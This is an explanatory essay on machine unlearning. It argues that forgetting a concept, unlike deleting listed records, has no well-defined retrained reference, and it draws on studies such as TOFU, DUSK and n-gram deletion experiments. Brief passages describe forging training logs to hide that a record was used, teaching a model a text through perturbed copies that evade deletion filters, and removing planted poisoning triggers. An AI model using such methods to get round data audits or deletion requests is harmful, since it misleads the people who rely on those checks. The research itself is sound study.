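# Why forgetting a concept has no retrain-from-scratch reference

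## The retrained model as the standard for deletion

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model. A model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training repeatedly adjusts to fit a collection of examples. Deleting an example from a database afterwards does not change the parameters, so whatever the example contributed to them stays. Early interest in the problem came largely from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on that data as well, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as unsettled.

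Machine unlearning suits some deletion requests well. UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants, who may withdraw at any time. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email that one of the team received after several participants withdrew. Suppose such an email lists 200 participants, and a researcher who receives it has trained a model on the records to predict disease. In principle, the obvious remedy is to delete those 200 rows and train the model again.

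Now suppose a company is asked to make its image generator forget Spiderman. The request doesn't list the training images to remove, and Spiderman appears in many kinds of them, from comic panels to photographs of people in costume, so someone first has to decide which images count. This request calls for concept-level forgetting, which removes a fact, topic, style or ability regardless of how or where in the data the model learned it. The Biobank request instead calls for example-level deletion, which removes the influence of a fixed, listed set of training records.

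### Exact and approximate deletion

The training set D is all the data the model trained on. The forget set S is the part to remove, and the retain set D∖S is the rest. The training procedure A is everything used to turn data into a model, including the architecture, the number of passes over the data, the way examples are drawn, and the training settings. The original model is A(D). The retrained reference is A(D∖S), the model produced by running the same procedure from scratch on the retain set.

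Cao and Yang named the field in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* and measured success against this reference. A simple spam filter that works by counting illustrates their method. If the training set has 1,000 spam messages and 300 of them contain the word "lottery", the filter stores the fraction 300/1,000. To delete one of those 300 messages, the filter subtracts one from both counts and stores 299/999. Training on only the other messages would produce the same fraction, so nothing of the deleted message is left. Cao and Yang call unlearning complete when the updated system gives the same predictions as a retrained one, including the same mistakes.

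Neural networks do not allow such simple subtraction. Their parameters also start from random values and the training examples arrive in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The reference therefore has to be a distribution of models. Ginart and colleagues gave the first definition that accounts for this randomness. Let U be a deletion algorithm that takes the original model, the forget set and the data. U performs exact unlearning if its output has the same probability distribution as A(D∖S).

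The definition does not say how U must achieve this. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) adopts much the same definition and meets it with a scheme called SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. When a record must be deleted, only the model for its shard needs retraining.

A looser version accepts small differences. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, took it over from Ginart and colleagues, who had borrowed its measure of closeness from differential privacy, a framework for bounding how much any one person's record can change an output. Stated for a forget set, (ε, δ)-unlearning requires two inequalities to hold for every dataset D, every forget set S and every collection R of possible models:

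Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

R can be any property, for instance "models that predict diabetes for patient 17". If retraining produces models with this property fairly often, the upper inequality requires the deletion algorithm to produce them nearly as often. If retraining rarely produces them, the lower inequality requires that the deletion algorithm not produce them often, a condition that leftover traces of the deleted records would violate. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, a property that 2 per cent of retrained models have must appear in between about 1.7 and 2.3 per cent of the unlearned ones. Setting both ε and δ to zero recovers exact unlearning.

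Neel and colleagues prove that their algorithm can meet this standard for convex models, where training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The algorithm starts from the old parameters, takes a few optimisation steps on the remaining data, and then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining difference from a retrained model. No comparable proof covers the large networks behind today's chatbots and image generators.

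### What makes the standard attractive, and what it assumes

The retrained model defines both what a deletion algorithm should produce and how to test it. Researchers can run the algorithm many times, retrain many times, and check whether the two sets of models can be told apart. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used this test at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Entrants received a small network trained on photographs of faces, with the forget set marked, and had to produce 512 unlearned models for comparison with 512 that the organisers had retrained in secret. On the organisers' measure of similarity, the retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12, and a crude baseline that ran training in reverse on the forget set about 0.06. The winner fell well short, and the organisers could measure the gap because they had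 retrained models to compare it with.

This standard also does not require anyone to say what the records mean. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair". A model trained on it may memorise the wrong label, but a model retrained without it would not call this cat a chair, so the unlearned model should not either. If the photograph is instead an ordinary cat photograph among thousands, a model retrained without it still recognises the cat, and the unlearned model should too. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, stress that successful deletion of this sort need not make a model fail on the forget set. It removes only what the model would not have known without those examples.

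Bourtoule and colleagues also treat retraining from scratch as a certificate to the data owner who asked for deletion, and they see it as an advantage that a non-expert can understand it.

This standard depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because they are so ordinary in the Biobank case. One is that someone can identify the records to delete. Ginart and colleagues define deletion as an operation that takes an index, the position of a record in the dataset. Neel and colleagues define a request as a data point paired with the instruction "delete". Neither definition allows a request to specify data by description.

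The training procedure must also stay fixed, since a reference with a different architecture or more passes over the data would reflect those changes as well as the deletion. SISA's deletion guarantee is exact relative to its own procedure, so the resulting model matches what SISA would have produced from the remaining data, not what ordinary training would have produced. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding lowered accuracy by 19.45 percentage points by one common measure, though starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop to about 2 points.

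Finally, subtracting the deleted rows from the training set must give the retain set. Removing 200 rows from 500,000 leaves 499,800, and nobody has to inspect those rows to decide whether they belong.

### The same parameters from different data

Even for 200 listed records, comparing a model with the retrained one cannot always show whether a record was used in training. Liu gives the example of a straight line fitted to points that lie exactly on it. Refitting without one of the points gives the same line, so nobody can tell from the line whether that point was ever in the data.

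Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that neural networks have the same problem. A network typically trains in small steps, each of which averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples and moves the parameters by that average. Averages over large batches from the same source tend to be close, because their variance is inversely proportional to batch size. An owner who has kept a full log of training can therefore find every step whose batch contained the unwanted record and look for another batch, without the record, that would have moved the parameters almost identically. With these substitutions, which Thudi and colleagues call forging, the log describes a run that never used the record but ends at the model the owner already has.

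The experiment used LeNet5 and a standard set of handwritten digits. It drew candidate batches at random from the data without the record and kept the one that fit best. With batches of 1,000 examples, the substitute step missed the original by roughly one part in a million, measured as distance between parameters. When the substitutes had to come from a pool of only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the data, the error was still below one in ten thousand. These are early results on a very small network, and the experiment forged a sample of individual steps, not an entire run. The mathematical argument covers any training that averages over batches, but it proves only that forgeable datasets exist, not what they look like.

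Thudi and colleagues conclude from this that unlearning is well defined only for procedures. An owner can claim to have run a particular algorithm and let outsiders audit it, but cannot prove deletion by showing a model. They think this invalidates approximate unlearning in general, which is probably too strong. The result applies most strongly to methods that are judged successful when one set of parameters is close to another. The (ε, δ) definition is already a condition on an algorithm, over every dataset and forget set, and a forger who hand-picks batches to imitate the old run is no longer following A. Thudi and colleagues reply in effect that a clever choice of sampling could make even the distributions coincide, which is why they want constraints on the training process itself. The Biobank researcher can still use the retrained model to define deletion, but checking that someone has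 met that definition requires more than inspecting the parameters.

### An expensive reference and an undefined one

For Spiderman, the problem arises earlier, in defining the forget set. Bogen and colleagues divide what people want models to forget into three kinds. Observed information appears explicitly in the training data, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number, the number alone, or every example that mentions Susan. Latent information appears in no single example but follows from patterns across them. If one text says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though this could be wrong if he attends by video. Higher-order concepts combine observed and latent information into coherent knowledge or skill. Their examples include Spiderman, Marie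 Curie, Cubism, gravity and mathematical reasoning.

Bogen and colleagues admit that the border between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary. The border between observed information and these two matters more, because dropping rows and retraining acts directly only on observed information. It may well weaken the other two, but nobody can guarantee by how much.

They illustrate the gap with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set has no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, though it includes personal photographs from places like Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model can still draw something that a court might find substantially similar to the character. CommonCanvas is therefore close to an ideal reference for "remove the unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse", but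 it is plainly not what anyone meant by "forget Mickey Mouse".

Two complaints about retraining are often confused. The older one is that it takes too much computation. Cao and Yang reported that Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, needed more than a day to retrain after the removal of one polluted sample, against less than a second with their updated counts. SISA was designed to make retraining faster, and did so by a factor of 4.63 on a dataset of purchases and 1.36 on ImageNet. Ginart and colleagues noted that every learning algorithm already supports deletion by retraining, so the challenge arises only because computation is limited. Retraining the largest models may be impractical, and Liu suggests saving up deletion requests for a periodic retraining, perhaps once a year. But all of these researchers know exactly which data they would leave out when retraining.

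The other complaint is that nobody has said what data to retrain on when the thing to be forgotten is a concept. Liu comes close to this in remarking that, apart from the expense of retraining, it can be a lot of work to find what to remove, such as every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). A patient enough reader could complete that search, but the problem is different when the reader needs instructions that the request does not contain. Liu asks whether forgetting Joe Biden includes forgetting the colour of Biden's cat. Similarly, an artist who wants a style forgotten can send samples but cannot gather everything online that adapts it, so the samples illustrate the request without defining how much it covers.

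Triantafillou and colleagues would use "untraining" for removing listed examples and "unlearning" for removing what those examples stand for. The reference for unlearning is a model retrained without the full concept set, meaning every training example that expresses the concept. Whether such a set exists is a separate question from how much computation it would take to retrain without it. With unlimited computation, the Biobank researcher could train a thousand models on the remaining records and estimate the whole reference distribution well. The company with the image generator could retrain on any number of retain sets, but it would still need someone to identify which of them left out Spiderman.

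## Defining a concept by all the examples that express it

Triantafillou and colleagues make the most careful attempt to define a retrained reference for a request like "forget Spiderman". Their reference is a model retrained without the full concept set, which is every example that expresses the concept. They begin their argument with how much a single example matters.

### What one example contributes

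The memorization score, which Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020, compares models trained with and without one example. For an example with input x and correct output y, it is

mem(x) = Pr[f(x) = y | f ∼ A(D)] − Pr[f(x) = y | f ∼ A(D∖{x})]

Here f ∼ A(D) means that f is a model drawn from the distribution that training on D produces. If the score is high, models tend to get the example right only when they have trained on it. The cross-influence score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, measures what the same removal does to a different example, with input x′ and correct output y′:

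xinf(x → x′) = Pr[f(x′) = y′ | f ∼ A(D)] − Pr[f(x′) = y′ | f ∼ A(D∖{x})]

The memorization and cross-influence scores can both be zero for every document that states a fact, even when the model learned the fact entirely from those documents. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 documents that give the year a certain bridge opened, and 98 per cent of models trained on all of them give the right year when asked. If any single document is removed and the model is retrained many times, the figure is still 98 per cent. Each document's memorization score is therefore 0.98 − 0.98 = 0, and its cross-influence on each of the other 999 is also 0. But if all 1,000 are removed, only 1 per cent of the retrained models give the right year, presumably by luck. The documents together account for 97 percentage points, even though their individual scores add up to zero.

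Real text shows much the same pattern. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted the memorization score to language models by measuring the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. For each of three collections of text, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and compared the models that had seen a given document with those that had not. A news item entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on its text by 65 percentage points. Notices about stock options, written from a common template, scored about 0.04. In the bridge example, a random quarter of the data would still contain about 250 of the 1,000 bridge documents, so models that had missed any one of them would still predict the year correctly.

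Triantafillou and colleagues use the two scores to describe what example-level deletion can do. If the forget set has little influence on itself or other examples, as with one bridge document, deleting it leaves the model unchanged. If it has high self-influence and low cross-influence, like the cat photograph labelled "chair", the model forgets it without getting worse at other predictions. If both are high, the model forgets it but also gets worse on other examples. Zhang and colleagues found a mild case of this in a news story about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI. Training on the story raised accuracy by about 12 points on a nearly identical report from another website, so deleting it would lower accuracy on both.

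Triantafillou and colleagues do not discuss forget sets that a model would predict well even without training on them, but that strongly affect its predictions on other examples. Such sets are probably rare, at least when they contain a single document, since Zhang and colleagues found that texts with small memorization scores also had little influence on other texts. But the bridge documents show that we can't predict the outcome for a large forget set from its members' individual scores.

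Training with differential privacy widens the gap between deleting a record and forgetting a fact. No single record can change the distribution of trained models by much, so the original model already meets the (ε, δ) condition from the previous section, and the deletion algorithm can return it unchanged. The guarantee weakens for k records. In its pure form, where δ is zero, ε becomes kε. With ε = 0.1, one bridge document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. For all 1,000 documents the limit is e^100, a 44-digit number too large to be a useful constraint. A model can therefore satisfy the guarantee for each document individually and still give the year when asked. Making it forget the year would require a large change to the model.

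### A reference for the whole concept

Definition 4.1 in Triantafillou and colleagues' paper starts from a behaviour or concept B. The full concept set, S-full, is the complete set of examples in D that capture B. The developer has only a forget set S, which contains some representative members of S-full. An algorithm U achieves concept-level forgetting if the models it produces, U(A(D), S, D), are indistinguishable in distribution from

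A(D∖S-full)

that is, from models retrained without any example of the concept. The definition deliberately leaves open how to measure indistinguishability, and the (ε, δ) inequalities would be one choice. It differs from distributional unlearning, a related proposal based on distances between data distributions, in keeping a retrained model as the reference.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the definition with a dataset of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and one star. A model retrained without these three still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star, because few other stars remain. To forget the concept "circle or star", the model must instead match one trained without any circles or stars. If the forget set already contains every example of the concept, forgetting the concept is the same task as example-level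 deletion.

When S contains only part of the concept, U has to generalise, which it could do in two ways. It could use S to search D for the rest of S-full and then delete everything it finds. Or it could change the model using S alone and rely on the change spreading to the rest of the concept, as ordinary learning spreads from training examples to new cases. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open when developers would do better to look for more of S-full and when they can trust the algorithm to generalise.

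Retraining does not help with examples the developer has not found, because they stay in the training set. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1 per cent of a training set and found that retraining without the known manipulated examples failed to repair the model even when 80 per cent of them were known. Another method removed a planted trigger with only 10 per cent known, but failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes.

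Goel and colleagues had a definite set of manipulated examples to find, since they had made the changes themselves, but a sample of a concept may not determine which set to look for. Suppose the company with the image generator supplies twenty pictures of Spiderman. They all belong to both the concept "Spiderman", with full set S₁, and the broader concept "Marvel superheroes", with full set S₂. U receives the same three inputs whichever concept the company has in mind, so it must produce the same distribution of models. But a model retrained without S₁ can still draw Captain America, while one retrained without S₂ presumably cannot, so no algorithm can match both. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a partial sample does not uniquely specify the concept. Calling the sample representative does not solve this, because twenty pictures can be representative only of a set that someone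 has already chosen.

Experiments with real knowledge show how much depends on information from outside the sample. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger disaster but keep its other knowledge of the space shuttle. They first ran six unlearning methods on data adapted from an earlier benchmark. The original model correctly answered 44 per cent of questions about the shuttle's other history. After unlearning, this fell to 0–16 per cent, depending on the method. With five of the six methods, the model could no longer identify the first letter to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

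Peleg and colleagues then wrote new training data that included questions the model should still answer, about the shuttle itself, other accidents and unrelated uses of the name. Accuracy on the knowledge to be kept rose for five of the six methods, in one case from 24 to 45 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the original model. They conclude that the retain set in effect defines the forget set. The facts about the disaster did not determine where forgetting should stop, so the researchers had to set that boundary themselves.

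A natural repair to Definition 4.1 would be to give U a description of the concept along with the sample, so that it could distinguish "Spiderman" from "Marvel superheroes". But someone would still have to decide which images the description covers, which the company already could not do.

### Authors who never existed

The definition works well when researchers create the concept themselves. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write twenty questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. A first attempt with 50 authors relied too heavily on GPT-4's defaults. Most of those authors were born in the 1970s, many in August, and their book titles often used words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". For the final version, the researchers fixed details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took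 title words from real books. This made the authors more varied and reduced the risk that their biographies would repeat patterns from existing models' training data.

Maini and colleagues then taught two language models about the authors by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small dataset. For the larger model, Llama-2-7B, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set is everything about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data. Nobody had written about these people before, so the full concept set for each author is that author's twenty pairs. The retrained reference starts from the same pretrained model and is fine-tuned only on the other authors' pairs. All the experiments ran on two graphics processors, so it was practical to train a separate reference model for each split.

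To compare an unlearned model with the reference, Maini and colleagues use a quantity called the truth ratio. For a question q, let ã be a paraphrase of the correct answer and let each â be one of five wrong answers in a similar form. If the right answer is that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, for instance, a wrong one says that she mainly writes romance. The truth ratio is

R(q) = [average over â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

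where |â| and |ã| are the lengths of the answers in tokens, so that longer answers are not at a disadvantage. A low ratio means that the model favours the truth. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the data.

Each model's truth ratios, one for every question in the forget set, form a distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the unlearned model and the reference, and converts it into a p-value, which Maini and colleagues call forget quality. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models. As a check, they compared reference models trained on 90, 95 and 99 per cent of the data with one another, and the p-values on forgotten authors were 0.77 or higher. Comparing a model trained on all the authors with one trained without 20 of them gave a p-value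 of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

None of the four simple unlearning methods in the original study passed. With 2 authors to forget, no method reached a p-value of 0.05. With more authors to forget, some did, but their models had become unusable. A model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities and so resemble a model that never saw the author. TOFU therefore reports a separate score for how well the model still answers other questions.

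Later methods have done better. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports acceptable forget quality for most methods when 2 authors must be forgotten, but with 20 authors, only two methods achieved meaningful forgetting on its two smaller models. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (October 2026) still used TOFU's reference models, to check whether authors deleted in earlier requests had resurfaced after later ones.

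The test has a serious weakness. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied a simple unlearning method to 2 authors, and the base-10 logarithm of the p-value improved from −20.73 to −5.03. The model still reproduced answers about those authors word for word. When they calculated the ratio with the original answers instead of paraphrases, the logarithm dropped to −31.05. Cho and colleagues prefer to sample answers from the unlearned model and the reference and measure the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. By this measure, many methods left the model further from the reference than it had been before unlearning. Both sides accept the reference, because it is clear what training without an author means in TOFU, but they disagree about how to measure the distance to it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), who would reserve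 the word "unlearning" for listed data, say in *Position* that several later studies use TOFU without the retrained model and count a failure to reproduce the answers as success.

TOFU gives every method the whole of S-full, so it does not test generalisation from a sample. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted it to do so in *Confess What You Know*. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 authors, then applied unlearning to only five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answers had fallen from nearly 1 to 0.31 for the targeted facts, 0.62 for the omitted facts, and 0.66 for facts about authors who were not targeted at all. The drop for the omitted facts was therefore little more than the general damage to the model. The experiment used one basic method and a small set of questions, but it shows that unlearning half of the facts about a person can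 have little targeted effect on the other half.

The same kind of design can work for pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from general text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained matching pairs of models on up to 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair also received inserted texts, including artificial biographies, each repeated a known number of times, up to 256. To keep these counts accurate, the researchers first removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched an insertion. They then tried to make the largest model forget some of the inserted texts while remembering similar ones. None of the three methods they tested achieved this, and all of them damaged the model's memory of the texts it was meant to keep. The researchers could measure this because they knew exactly what they had inserted.

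No such record exists for the Challenger disaster. A model could have learned about it from news reports, encyclopaedia articles, engineering textbooks, obituaries of the astronauts or lists of accidents, and nobody planted or counted these texts. Maini and colleagues limited TOFU to fine-tuning so that they would not have to search pretraining data for what a model had already been trained on about a person. They expect most requests to come from private individuals whom few documents mention, such as the subject of a single Wikipedia article, and for those people TOFU is a reasonable approximation of the real problem. For presidents, superheroes and pop stars, they question what forgetting would mean. They also acknowledge that in practice someone must find the forget set before unlearning can start, and that TOFU skips this step.

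Kim and colleagues suggest a way around the search. They prompt the model repeatedly about a person, keep the claims that appear consistently in its answers, and build a forget set from those. This could produce a much better list of facts than the person could write unaided. As Kim and colleagues point out, however, the list does not show which documents the model learned those facts from, so nobody could use it alone to retrain the model without those documents.

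### What the full concept set has to be

Triantafillou and colleagues concede several of these limits. They call Definition 4.1 a sketch and say that in practice it may be impossible to specify an S-full containing every instance of a behaviour. They note that researchers often work on large pretrained models whose training data they don't control, so the forget set may not be part of that data, though they think a broader definition could allow for this. They also exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which may have no natural S-full. Their definition applies only where removing a well-defined subset of the data gives a meaningful reference.

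For a concept like Spiderman, that restriction leaves three conditions for S-full to meet. The first is that someone can find S-full by applying a rule that decides whether each example in D belongs to it. For a TOFU author, the rule is to check whether a pair is one of the twenty that GPT-4 wrote for that author. For Spiderman, the rule would have to decide whether to include a crowd scene with a small red and blue figure at the back, or a picture of someone else with a caption that mentions Spiderman.

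Removing S-full also has to be enough to make the model forget. In the example with circles and stars, Triantafillou and colleagues assume that a model retrained without those shapes will fail on them, but the definition does not guarantee this. One of TOFU's invented authors is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and a model never trained on anything about him might still guess from his name that he comes from Kuwait. This is harmless in example-level deletion, since the retrained model is allowed to guess. But if the request was to make the model unable to answer, a model that matches the reference could still fail to meet it.

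Finally, S-full has to be unique, since a different set gives a different reference. Defining S-full by its effect, as whatever must be removed before the model stops giving the answer, is one way to try to ensure that removal is enough, but it makes uniqueness harder to achieve. In the bridge example, ten documents might be too few to teach a model the year. Removing any 990 of the 1,000 would then be enough, and each choice would leave a different ten documents in the training set.

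## Duplicates and paraphrases that survive a deletion

A full concept set is useful only if someone can find everything in it, which for text requires deciding when two passages count as the same. Suppose a developer is asked to make a model forget the year the bridge from the earlier example opened, and starts from one sentence in the training data: "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932 after six years of work." An exact-match rule finds only the pages that contain this sentence word for word.

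N-gram overlap is a looser rule. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a page matches if it shares an n-gram with the sentence. If n is 5 and each word is one token, any page with the phrase "opened to traffic in 1932" matches, including one about a tunnel that opened the same year. A near-duplicate rule allows small changes anywhere in the passage, for instance by counting the token changes needed to turn one passage into another. It finds a badly scanned copy with an error in every fourth word, which the n-gram rule misses. A paraphrase rule compares content, so it should also find "Drivers first crossed the river here in 1932", which shares almost no wording with the original.

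Each rule selects a different forget set and so gives a different retrained reference. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, note that most research on language models relies on some form of n-gram overlap, because it is simple and takes little computation. But developers use different values of n. To check whether test questions had leaked into their training data, GPT-4's developers looked for shared runs of 50 characters, and Llama 3's looked for shared runs of 8 tokens.

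### Retraining without the matching text

Liu and colleagues tested what these rules leave behind. They trained a language model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case where it produced the next 25 exactly. For a 1.6-billion-parameter model, this yielded 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens each.

Next they deleted every 50-token stretch of the training data that matched one of these sequences under a chosen n-gram rule, and trained a new model of the same design on what was left. This new model is a true retrained reference for the forget set that the rule selects. Finally, they gave it the same 25-token openings to see which of the deleted sequences it could still complete. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

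| Shared run that triggers deletion | Share of training tokens deleted | Share of sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact match) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

Results were similar at three other model sizes, from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The retrained models still completed 40 to 48 per cent of the sequences after exact-match deletion, but 1 to 2 per cent after the strictest deletion.

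The strictest rule deleted 31 per cent of the training data, most of which presumably had nothing in common with the sequences except a common phrase. A model retrained on the rest differs from the original in far more than its memory of those sequences, so it is a poor reference for the effect of deleting them alone.

Near-duplicates explain many of the completions. One sequence that survived deletion quoted the Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution. Other pages in the training data quoted the same passage with an ellipsis, a missing comma or a stray space, so the exact-match rule did not remove them. Templates had a similar effect. One website had a page offering "a selection of articles related to" the history of the atomic nucleus. Pages on Sufi texts and the creation of Adam used the same sentences and remained in the data, so the retrained model only had to insert the right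 title.

Stricter rules removed most such cases, and the sequences that survived were increasingly simple patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and the American states in alphabetical order. Liu and colleagues found no completions they would call creative. But when given the terms of office of George Washington and John Adams, a model retrained under the strictest rule continued with the correct dates for Thomas Jefferson and James Madison. Pattern completion explains the numbered list but not the dates, which the model presumably learned from pages that gave them in some other form.

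Searching the whole training set for near-duplicates is slow, so Liu and colleagues did it for only six surviving sequences. They found near-duplicates of all six, but this is a small sample for judging why sequences survive. The 40 per cent figure also does not apply to text in general, because the experiment covered only sequences that the first model could already reproduce verbatim, and many of these were boilerplate that websites repeat thousands of times.

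Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found an even higher rate in a replication reported in *Train Once, Answer All*. It was one of ten experiments they ran during a single training run of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. They took 1,000 sequences that an earlier version of the model had memorised and replaced every training passage that contained any of them word for word. The new model still completed 74.4 per cent of the sequences, according to the main text, though the supplement gives only "above 60%". They tested only exact-match deletion, so they did not replicate the results for the stricter rules. Many of the memorised documents they found were software licences and advertisements for family-history websites, which exist in many slightly different copies. The training set was also about six times as large as the one Liu and colleagues used,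 which probably left more of those copies in place.

Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular text, since even retraining from scratch failed to stop it. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the request. If one website asks for its copy of the Sixth Amendment to be deleted, retraining has succeeded even though the model can still recite the passage, because it learned the text from pages that nobody asked to remove. If the request is for the model to stop reciting the amendment, the forget set was too small because it left out those other pages.

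### Teaching a text without including it

Someone can also deliberately exploit the gaps in a matching rule. Liu and colleagues chose three short texts that were too recent for their models to have seen, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and part of a Google announcement about a quantum chip. For each text, they made up to 2,000 damaged copies designed to share no long run of tokens with the original. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters on these copies and asked the models to complete the original.

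One method cut the text into overlapping chunks and surrounded each chunk with random tokens. Models mostly failed to learn the text from 25-token chunks, and only some succeeded with 100-token chunks. Replacing individual tokens at random worked much better. Even with half of the tokens in each copy replaced, the smallest model learned to produce the original word for word. The replaced positions differ between copies, so each original token remains in roughly half of them, while the random replacements vary. The model can therefore learn the original as the version that best fits all the copies.

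Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked. A person can still read "THIS Is A stRing", but a language model receives quite different tokens from those in "This is a string". Success often took only a few training steps, and larger models generally did better with the same copies.

These copies were artificial, and making them required the original text. Liu and colleagues did not achieve the same effect with naturally occurring data, but they note that excerpts and careless transcriptions alter text in similar ways. Facts survive deletion even more easily, because a hundred writers who describe the bridge in their own words will vary almost everything except its name and the year.

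### The same facts in different documents

DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), distinguishes deleting a document from deleting its facts. Its five documents describe 120 invented professors in different styles, including a set of interviews, a newspaper-style report and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear in no other. The forget set is one document, and the retain set is the other four.

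The retrained reference is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned only on the retain set. Jeung and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. On questions about the 12 professors who appear only in the deleted document, the model trained on all five documents scored 83.8 and the retrained model scored 5.2. On questions about the 60 professors who also appear in other documents, the scores were 98.6 and 98.3. Deleting the document therefore removed almost all the information unique to it but left the information repeated elsewhere almost intact.

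Jeung and colleagues regard this as the correct outcome. They imagine a newspaper that wants its report of an earthquake in Japan removed from a model, when Wikipedia describes the same earthquake in different words. The newspaper can object to the use of its article, but it has no claim to the earthquake's magnitude or date. A model retrained without the article is the right reference for that request.

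None of the nine unlearning methods tested came close to it. Scores for the professors who should have been forgotten ranged from 24.3 to 55.1, and scores for the shared professors fell to between 33.5 and 74.0. Most methods damaged the shared facts proportionally more than the facts found only in the retain set. Unlearning the document's text weakened facts that other documents still supported, but left intact much of the information found only in that document.

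Suppose one of the 60 shared professors asks the model to forget her. The same retrained model is almost useless as a reference, because it can still answer questions about her nearly perfectly. The forget set would have to include her profile from all five documents. That is easy in DUSK, but for a real professor it would mean finding university pages, conference programmes, interviews and prize announcements, many of which would share no sentence with the others.

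### Unlearning from a few wordings

Most developers who try to make a model forget a person or a book skip this search. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and report that the usual approach is to collect samples about the target and unlearn those. This works only if forgetting the samples also makes the model forget every other way of stating the same facts.

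Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested how well unlearning carries over to different forms of question. They tried to make two language models forget 200 famous people, then measured how much the probability of correct answers fell. One method trained the model to refuse plain questions about a person. On Llama 3, this cut the probability by 58 per cent for plain questions, 34 per cent for fill-in-the-blank sentences and less than 6 per cent for multiple-choice questions. A model that no longer said when Stephen King was born could therefore still often pick the right year from a list.

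Methods trained on ordinary prose spread their effect more evenly but still worked less well on some kinds of question. Gradient ascent, which adjusts the model to make the given text less likely, cut the probability by 42 per cent for plain questions but by only 15 per cent when the model had to spell out its answer letter by letter. Ye and colleagues suggest that such methods suppress particular tokens more than the knowledge behind them. Their own method changes how the model represents a name, for instance so that it treats Stephen King as Donald Trump. This did better on most tests but cut the probability by only 25 per cent for multiple-choice questions on Llama 3. Guessing limits how far multiple-choice scores can fall, but it can't explain why the refusal method barely changed them.

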